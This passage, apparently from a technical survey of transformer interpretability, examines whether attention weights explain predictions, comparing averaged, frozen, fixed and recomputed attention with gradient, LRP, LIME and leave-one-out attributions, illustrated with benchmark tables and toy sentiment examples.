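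Redundancy among heads may also explain why freezing some of them causes only small losses. Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out in their review of experiments on attention heads, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, that if two heads do the same job, removing either one has little effect, while removing both can have a large one. The heads that Hassid and colleagues froze without loss may therefore have been doing something specific to each text that the remaining heads could also do.

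### Reading the matrix of a single text

Suppose one head's weights for a review show "great" attending strongly to "not", the word just before it. If the head's averaged matrix puts most of every row's weight on the previous position, "great" would have attended to whatever came before it, so the weight is weak evidence that the model detected the negation. Printing the averaged matrix next to the heat map is an easy way to check. Only the difference between them can be specific to this text, and some of that difference may come from a fixed preference for certain words, which averaging by position also removes from the matrix.

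The size of the difference between computed and averaged weights is a poor guide to its importance. Li and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B, an openly available language model with 1,152 heads, without further training. They chose which heads to freeze either by how little their weights varied between texts or by how small the KL divergence was between their computed and averaged weights. The original model's accuracy on SST-2 was 88.7%. Freezing 20% of the heads reduced it to 88.0% when they were chosen for low variance and to 63.1% when they were chosen for low divergence. With the low-divergence heads frozen, the model gave the same label to 721 of the 872 sentences.

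This is surprising, because the heads with low divergence are the ones whose weights look most like their averages. When Li and colleagues froze 10% of the heads, the median divergence was 0.296 for this group and 0.578 for the heads with low variance, yet accuracy was again lower when the low-divergence heads were frozen. Small differences between a head's heat map and its average can therefore matter a great deal. Finding out whether they do requires freezing the head and running the text again.

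PAPA's scores don't show whether the attention weights decided the prediction for a single text. On SST-2, the smaller RoBERTa mislabels 9% of the sentences with its original attention and 13% with averaged attention, so averaging could have changed anywhere between 4% and 22% of the labels. Hassid and colleagues conclude that explanations based on attention matrices "might not be crucial for models' success". That is a reasonable reading of results over whole datasets, but the weights could still have decided some individual predictions.

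### Models trained with fixed mixing

Other researchers removed per-instance attention before training, so that the whole network could adapt. *FNet* (Lee-Thorp, Ainslie and colleagues, 2021) replaced BERT's attention with a Fourier transform, a fixed formula that mixes information across all positions. Its coefficients can be negative, so they aren't attention weights. After pretraining and fine-tuning, FNet scored 95 on SST-2, compared with 93 for BERT. On the two MNLI validation sets, FNet scored 72 and 73, compared with 84 and 81 for BERT.

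These MNLI results improve on the earlier comparison between single texts and pairs of texts. The 26.6-point loss that Vashishth and colleagues found on MultiNLI was partly due to removing one of the two sentences. FNet processes both sentences and loses 8 to 12 points. So weights computed from the text seem to help with comparing sentences, though much less than the 2019 figures suggested.

The kind of fixed mixing matters too. When random matrices replaced the Fourier transform, scores fell to 76 on SST-2 and about 50 on MNLI. Lee-Thorp and colleagues also built a hybrid with just two ordinary attention layers, which recovered about half of the lost points on MNLI.

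Tay, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesizer*, trained one attention matrix for each head and used it for every text. On English-to-German translation, this scored 27.27 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, compared with 27.67 for ordinary attention. When they left the matrices at their random starting values, the score was 23.89. The learned matrices did worse on summarising news articles, where Tay and colleagues suspect that interactions between the words of each text are important.

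In *Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation* (2020), fixed bell-shaped weights within each sentence produced translations about as good as those from learned attention. Attention from the translation back to the source sentence mattered more. Vashishth and colleagues had tested that kind of attention, which helps explain why their translation scores fell so sharply.

### Tasks that need weights computed from the text

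*Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, a more recent paper, covers a wider range of tasks and tests two variants of a transformer. In one, each head uses the same fixed random attention matrix for every text. In the other, called Frozen-QK, training never changes the parameters that produce the queries and keys, but the model still computes the queries, keys and attention weights from each text.

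| Task | Ordinary transformer | Frozen-QK | Fixed random matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews (sentiment) | 90.55% | 90.86% | 92.56% |
| Balanced brackets | 95.80% | 97.38% | 96.17% |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 98.58% | 100% | 100% |
| Looking up a value by its key | 100% | 97.01% | 11.24% |
| Following a chain of earlier tokens | 99.99% | 96.73% | 48.58% |
| Wikipedia text (log perplexity, lower is better) | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.73 |

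In the look-up task, the model gets a list of up to 30 random key-value pairs and has to return the value for a given key, which a fixed attention matrix can't locate. Frozen-QK handles the task almost perfectly, so the attention weights for this task must depend on the text, but the parameters that compute them can stay untrained.

Fixed random matrices are enough for the Yelp reviews, and accuracy doesn't depend on how many of them the model has. This suggests that a review's words, taken together, mostly determine its sentiment, wherever they occur. But the ordinary transformer used for comparison is only 90.55% accurate, while the ordinary LSTM of Mohankumar and colleagues was 95.6% accurate on Yelp reviews, though perhaps on a different selection. A stronger classifier might get the harder reviews right by using context that fixed matrices can't provide.

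Text prediction suffers much more. The difference of 0.95 in log perplexity on Wikipedia text makes perplexity about 2.6 times as high. Xue and colleagues found an even clearer contrast in models with about 500 million parameters. On LAMBADA, accuracy was 22.9% with ordinary attention and 1.3% or 1.4% with the same attention weights for every text. The average over seven language understanding tasks fell only from 51.9% to between 48.0% and 50.0%, where guessing gives 39.9%. But some of these tasks were too hard for any of the models. On BoolQ, the ordinary model scored 56.6%, below the 62.2% it would have got by always giving the more common answer.

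These results cast doubt on one of Hassid and colleagues' explanations. PAPA hurt BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa more at predicting missing words than at the other tasks, raising log perplexity by 1 to 1.5. Hassid and colleagues thought this was because the models had been trained on that task and couldn't adapt. They cited ELECTRA, which was trained differently and whose log perplexity rose by only 0.44. But ELECTRA was already much worse at predicting missing words (3.51, compared with around 2 for the others), so its performance had less room to fall. Xue and colleagues' models had fixed attention from the start of training, which gave them plenty of time to adapt, and they still predicted words badly.

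Qwen3-4B is a better test of classification than these small models because it performs well on both BoolQ and SST-2 with its ordinary attention. When Li and colleagues froze the 30% of its heads with the lowest variance, accuracy fell from 88.7% to 85.4% on SST-2 and from 84.5% to 73.1% on BoolQ. The model kept about nine tenths of its advantage over always giving the more common answer on SST-2, but only half on BoolQ. This gives more reason to expect text-specific attention weights in BoolQ's questions about a passage than in SST-2's film reviews.

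A model doesn't need ordinary attention everywhere. When Xue and colleagues kept it in every other layer, accuracy on LAMBADA recovered to between 20.3% and 22.0%. Li and colleagues trained models on a look-up task with eight pairs and tested them with 64. A model that had a quarter of its heads frozen during pretraining was 54.4% accurate, compared with 26.2% for the ordinary model. Freezing heads in a model that had already learned the task brought no consistent benefit, so the advantage seems to depend on training with the heads frozen.

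The heads that retrieve information may also change within a single text. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) finds that the set of heads retrieving information from the context varies from one step to the next as a language model writes. Choosing heads according to the model's current state gave more accurate retrieval than using a fixed set based on overall statistics. A ranking of heads over a whole dataset, such as PAPA's, can therefore miss a head that matters only at certain points in certain texts.

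## Holding a text's attention fixed while measuring which words matter

Several explanation methods run a model on a text, freeze the attention weights it computes, and then measure how much each word affects the output. Unlike averaging, this keeps everything specific to the text. But the frozen weights don't change when a word does, so the measurement misses part of the word's effect.

### Two routes from a word to the output

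In the LSTM classifier, the output before $\sigma$ is $s = \sum_t \alpha_t p_t$, the sum of the polarities multiplied by their weights. Let $x_k$ be any number in the embedding of word $k$. By the product rule,

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_k} = \sum_t \alpha_t \frac{\partial p_t}{\partial x_k} + \sum_t p_t \frac{\partial \alpha_t}{\partial x_k}$$

The first sum is the word's effect through the vectors, and the second is its effect through the attention weights. Holding those weights fixed removes the second sum.

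Holding attention fixed can hide a word's importance, as the toy review "great film dull trailer" shows. Its weights are 0.6, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, and its output is +0.8. If "trailer" replaces "film", both adjectives are next to "trailer" and get equal weights, so they cancel out and the output falls to 0. With the original weights held fixed, the same replacement changes nothing, because both nouns have a polarity of 0. A fixed-attention explanation would therefore give "film" no importance, even though it made "great" count more than "dull".

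Fixing attention doesn't remove all context. In an LSTM, "film" can also change the polarity at the position of "great", and the first sum includes that effect.

Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed gradients to compare with those weights. They argue that this is the natural choice for judging a heat map, because it measures the effect of a small change to a word while the attention weights stay as the map shows them. This choice doesn't explain the weak correlations they found, because their leave-one-out measure, which recomputes the weights after each word is deleted, agreed with the heat maps no better.

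### What the weights leave out

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, derive the exact gradient for a transformer classifier with a single attention layer. Each word's vector depends only on the word and its position, so the two sums reduce to two terms. For one head, in the notation used here,

$$\nabla_{e_t} s = \alpha_t \, \theta + \alpha_t \, (p_t - s) \, v$$

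where $e_t$ is the embedding at position $t$, $\theta$ is the direction that raises its polarity, and $v$ is the direction that raises its attention score. Only the first term remains when the weights are constants. The second is zero for a word whose polarity equals the output, and grows as the two move apart.

Both terms contain $\alpha_t$, which Lopardo and colleagues think partly explains why attention weights and gradients correlate at all, though they caution that this may not hold for deeper models. But if the last layer maps a word's vector to zero, the word contributes nothing to the output, however large its attention weight is.

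The weights also can't show whether a word counts for or against a prediction, because they are never negative. In one example, a sentiment classifier's attention weights rank "popular" as the most important word. Other methods rank "questionable" higher, and the two that can show direction in this example both mark it as negative. These two are gradient × input, which multiplies a word's gradient by its embedding, and LIME, which removes random sets of words and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs.

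LIME recomputes the attention weights for every altered text. Even so, Lopardo and colleagues prove that for long texts its score for a word is approximately

$$\frac{3}{2}\big(\alpha_t \, p_t - \alpha_{h,t} \, p_{h,t}\big)$$

where $h$ marks the placeholder token that LIME puts in place of removed words. The first product, weight times polarity, is exactly what a fixed-attention explanation assigns to the word. The proof assumes that no word repeats and that attention scores stay within fixed limits, so it doesn't cover a long text in which one word takes nearly all the weight.

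### Contributions that add up to the output

People who use explanations often want the words' contributions to add up to the output, a property called conservation. Gradient × input has this property in some simple networks but not in transformers, as Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) show in *XAI for Transformers*.

The toy review "truly great film" illustrates the problem. Suppose its attention scores are 0, 2.08 and 0, which produce the weights 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and the output is 1.6. The last column below shows how much the output falls when each word is deleted on its own and the other weights are rescaled.

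| Word | Gradient × input, weights fixed | Gradient × input, full | Deleting the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| truly | 0 | 0 | −0.18 |
| great | 1.6 | 2.27 | 1.6 |
| film | 0 | 0 | −0.18 |
| Sum | 1.6 | 2.27 | 1.24 |

With the attention weights fixed, the words' contributions add up to the output. With the full gradient, their sum exceeds the output by 0.67, the covariance between the words' scores and polarities under the attention weights. Ali and colleagues prove a similar result for a transformer head, where the covariance counts twice because the input determines both the queries and the keys.

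Full gradient × input can also depend on something that doesn't affect the model's output. If all three embeddings shared a component that raised every score by 10 and left the polarities alone, the attention weights and the output would stay the same. But full gradient × input would now give "great" 5.47 and the other two words −1.6 each, while the fixed-attention contributions wouldn't change.

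Ali and colleagues treat attention weights as constants in layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the output and divides it among the inputs one layer at a time. They do the same with the scaling factor in LayerNorm, a step that rescales the vectors and makes almost all the relevance disappear under ordinary gradient × input. This takes only a few extra commands in the model's code to stop the gradient at these points.

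To test the explanations, they replaced every word with a placeholder and restored the words from most to least important. The table gives the area under the curve of the correct label's probability, so higher is better.

| Order of words | IMDb | SST-2 | Hateful tweets | Emotions in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.673 | 0.664 | 0.640 | 0.516 |
| Last-layer attention weights | 0.708 | 0.712 | 0.663 | 0.542 |
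| Gradient × input | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.772 | 0.652 |
| Attention fixed | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.797 | 0.675 |
| LayerNorm scaling fixed | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.829 | 0.735 |
| Both fixed | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.838 | 0.750 |

The attention weights alone do only slightly better than a random order. Fixing them helps a little on three of these datasets and hurts on IMDb. Most of the improvement comes from fixing LayerNorm. In a second test, which removes the least important words first and measures the change in output, fixing attention in addition to LayerNorm makes more difference. On SST-2, it reduces the error from 1.78 to 1.56.

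Ali and colleagues also used the method to look for bias in a public sentiment classifier. They found no consistent difference between male and female names, but "lee" and "barry" were among the names that pushed predictions most towards positive and "chan" among those that pushed them most towards negative. They suggest that the method separates a name's contribution from that of the other words. It does this for the name's effect through the vectors, but a name could also change how much attention the model gives to the rest of the sentence, and the method would not detect such a bias.

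### Is it better to follow the weights back?

AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) is designed to include the route through the attention weights, which Ali and colleagues leave out. At each attention step, it assigns half the relevance to the word vectors and half to the weights, then passes the weights' half back through the softmax to the queries and keys.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on BERT classifiers fine-tuned on SST and IMDb. It used leave-one-out as the standard, computed by hiding one token at a time from the attention mechanism. The deletion score in the table is the gap between the model's outputs when the least important words are removed first and when the most important words are removed first. Higher is better for both measures.

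| Method | SST: correlation with leave-one-out | SST: deletion score | IMDb: correlation with leave-one-out | IMDb: deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| LRP with attention fixed | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0.78 | 1 | 3.14 |

Fixing attention more than doubles the correlation on SST but makes almost no difference on IMDb. AttnLRP still scores slightly better on the SST deletion metric.

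The SST correlation is surprising, because leave-one-out lets the attention weights change and the better-performing method doesn't. You and colleagues attribute it partly to the straight-line approximation that AttnLRP uses for the softmax. In the toy classifier, the slope of the output with respect to a word's score is $\alpha_t(p_t - s)$, while deleting the word changes the output by

$$\frac{\alpha_t \, (p_t - s)}{1 - \alpha_t}$$

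Deleting a word with an attention weight of 0.99 has 100 times the effect that the slope suggests. Holding attention fixed ignores the word's effect through the attention weights, but by luck this can be more accurate than approximating that effect badly. In "truly great film", where the other words are neutral, fixed attention gives "great" exactly its leave-one-out effect of 1.6.

You and colleagues also fixed the attention in some layers and used AttnLRP in the others. Fixing the attention improved the correlation most in the middle and later layers. On SST, fixing a single layer helped most around layers 6 and 10 of the 12, and when they fixed layers cumulatively from the first, the correlation rose steeply from layer 6. In earlier layers, tracing relevance back through the attention weights, as AttnLRP does, could be the better choice.

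They also found that the relevances AttnLRP's rule for products assigns depend on the order of multiplication. For 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, the rule gives the three numbers relevances of 6, 6 and 12 if the first two are multiplied first, and 12, 6 and 6 if the last two are. In small image classifiers without a softmax, two orders of multiplication produced the same predictions, but their explanations had a correlation of only 0.79. A softmax prevents this reordering in an ordinary transformer, so it isn't clear how much the fault matters for BERT.

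Leave-one-out is also a questionable standard. On IMDb, its deletion score is 3.14, less than half the score of either LRP method. A long review usually contains several signs of its sentiment, so deleting one may change little even if together they decide the label. The SST result shows that fixed attention can predict the effect of removing one word fairly well, but not that it ranks all the words correctly.

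### Learning importance from attention patterns

*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) trains a small network called ExpNet to interpret the attention weights of a fine-tuned BERT classifier, which stays unchanged. For each token, ExpNet takes 24 weights from the classifier's last layer. Twelve are the weights from the start token to that token, one per head, and the other twelve are the weights from that token back to the start token. ExpNet converts them into a probability that the token is important.

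ExpNet learns from examples in which people or a language model marked the words that justify the label. Mihaila trained it on two tasks and tested it on a third, and people marked the words for all the tests. HateXplain contains hateful and offensive posts, and CoLA contains grammatically unacceptable sentences. The scores are F1 for picking the marked tokens.

| Method | SST-2 | CoLA | HateXplain |
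|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| Average last-layer attention | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Best of 12 existing methods | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

ExpNet has the highest F1 on every task, and it transfers to tasks it wasn't trained on. However, a random choice beats all 12 existing methods on CoLA, so Mihaila's reported 31% gain over the best of them is a weak result. The gain over a random choice is 21%.

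The way words are selected also favours ExpNet, because it can choose a different number of tokens for each text, while the existing methods had to mark a fixed number per dataset, such as 15 for every CoLA sentence. In a comparison of rankings, which needs no cut-off, some gradient methods did slightly better than ExpNet on CoLA and HateXplain.

More importantly, these scores measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. ExpNet learns which words people would mark, and both its training and its tests exclude texts the classifier got wrong.

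ExpNet also has no access to the word vectors, the last layer or the prediction. If someone reversed the last layer's parameters so that every positive prediction became negative, the attention weights and ExpNet's explanations would stay the same. ExpNet therefore has the problem that Lopardo and colleagues describe, because no method can recover the direction of a word's effect on this particular model from the attention weights alone.

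Last-layer attention weights are also hard to attribute to individual words. Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, traced vectors through transformers and found that by the middle layers, the vector at a word's position had become much less similar to the word's original embedding. A last-layer weight therefore applies to a mixture of words. LRP with fixed attention handles this better because it follows contributions through all the layers back to the original embeddings.

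### Recording the weights and running the model again

A model can also be run with attention weights it computed earlier. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, did this to test whether particular heads make language models worse at predicting how long people take to read each word. Removing a head normally changes the input to every later layer, so later heads also compute different attention weights. To prevent this, they recorded all the weights in one run, then removed the head in a second run that reused them. Removing a head could then change the vectors that later heads passed on, but not their attention weights.

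Aoyama and Wilcox report that ordinary removal gave similar results, but don't provide figures for the comparison. If the results were similar, single heads affected this measure mainly through the vectors. The experiment didn't identify any heads as the cause. Of 200 correlations between how specialised the heads were and the effect of removing them, none remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

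The same procedure could separate the two routes by which a word affects a classifier's output. An experimenter would replace the word and run the text twice, once with the recorded weights and once with newly computed ones. When "trailer" replaces "film" in the toy review, the output stays at 0.8 in the first run and falls to 0 in the second, so the word's entire effect goes through the weights. Unlike a gradient, this test doesn't rely on a linear approximation, but the altered text may be unlike the training data.

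### Why the weights took those values

Attribution graphs have the same gap on a larger scale. *Circuit Tracing* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, introduced these graphs to show the steps that lead from a prompt to a language model's next word. The method replaces the parts of the model that process each position separately with a substitute built from more interpretable features, and traces how the features affect one another. According to Knowledge Atlas's summary of the paper, attention stays frozen at its values for that prompt, which makes the effects between features linear. The largest substitute, according to the same summary, predicts the same top word as the original model for only 50% of prompts.

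An attribution graph can therefore show that information moved from "not" to "great", but not why the head attended to "not". For tasks that depend on finding the right earlier word, choosing where to attend may be the most important step. A few months later, in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) explained attention patterns through pairs of features and added the results to the graphs. They could do this because an attention score is a dot product of a query and a key. If the query and key are each sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, such as one for praise at "great" and one for negation at "not".

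Others have since worked on the same problem. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University replaces the attention layers with interpretable parts as well, and Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers the resulting graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) uses a single run of the original model to look for the parts of the vectors that cause a head to attend to a particular token. These studies all concern language models, but the heads of a transformer classifier compute their attention scores in the same way.

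A fixed-attention explanation holds the attention weights for one prediction fixed and computes each word's contribution. In "great film dull trailer", "great" has a weight of 0.6 and contributes +1.2, while "dull" has a weight of 0.2 and contributes −0.4, which accounts for the whole output of 0.8. These contributions would be the same if the weights had come from a fixed list of words. Averaged weights would make the two contributions cancel, so the positive output depends on weights specific to this review. But neither calculation shows that "great" got the larger weight because of "film". Showing this requires changing "film" and letting the model recompute its weights.
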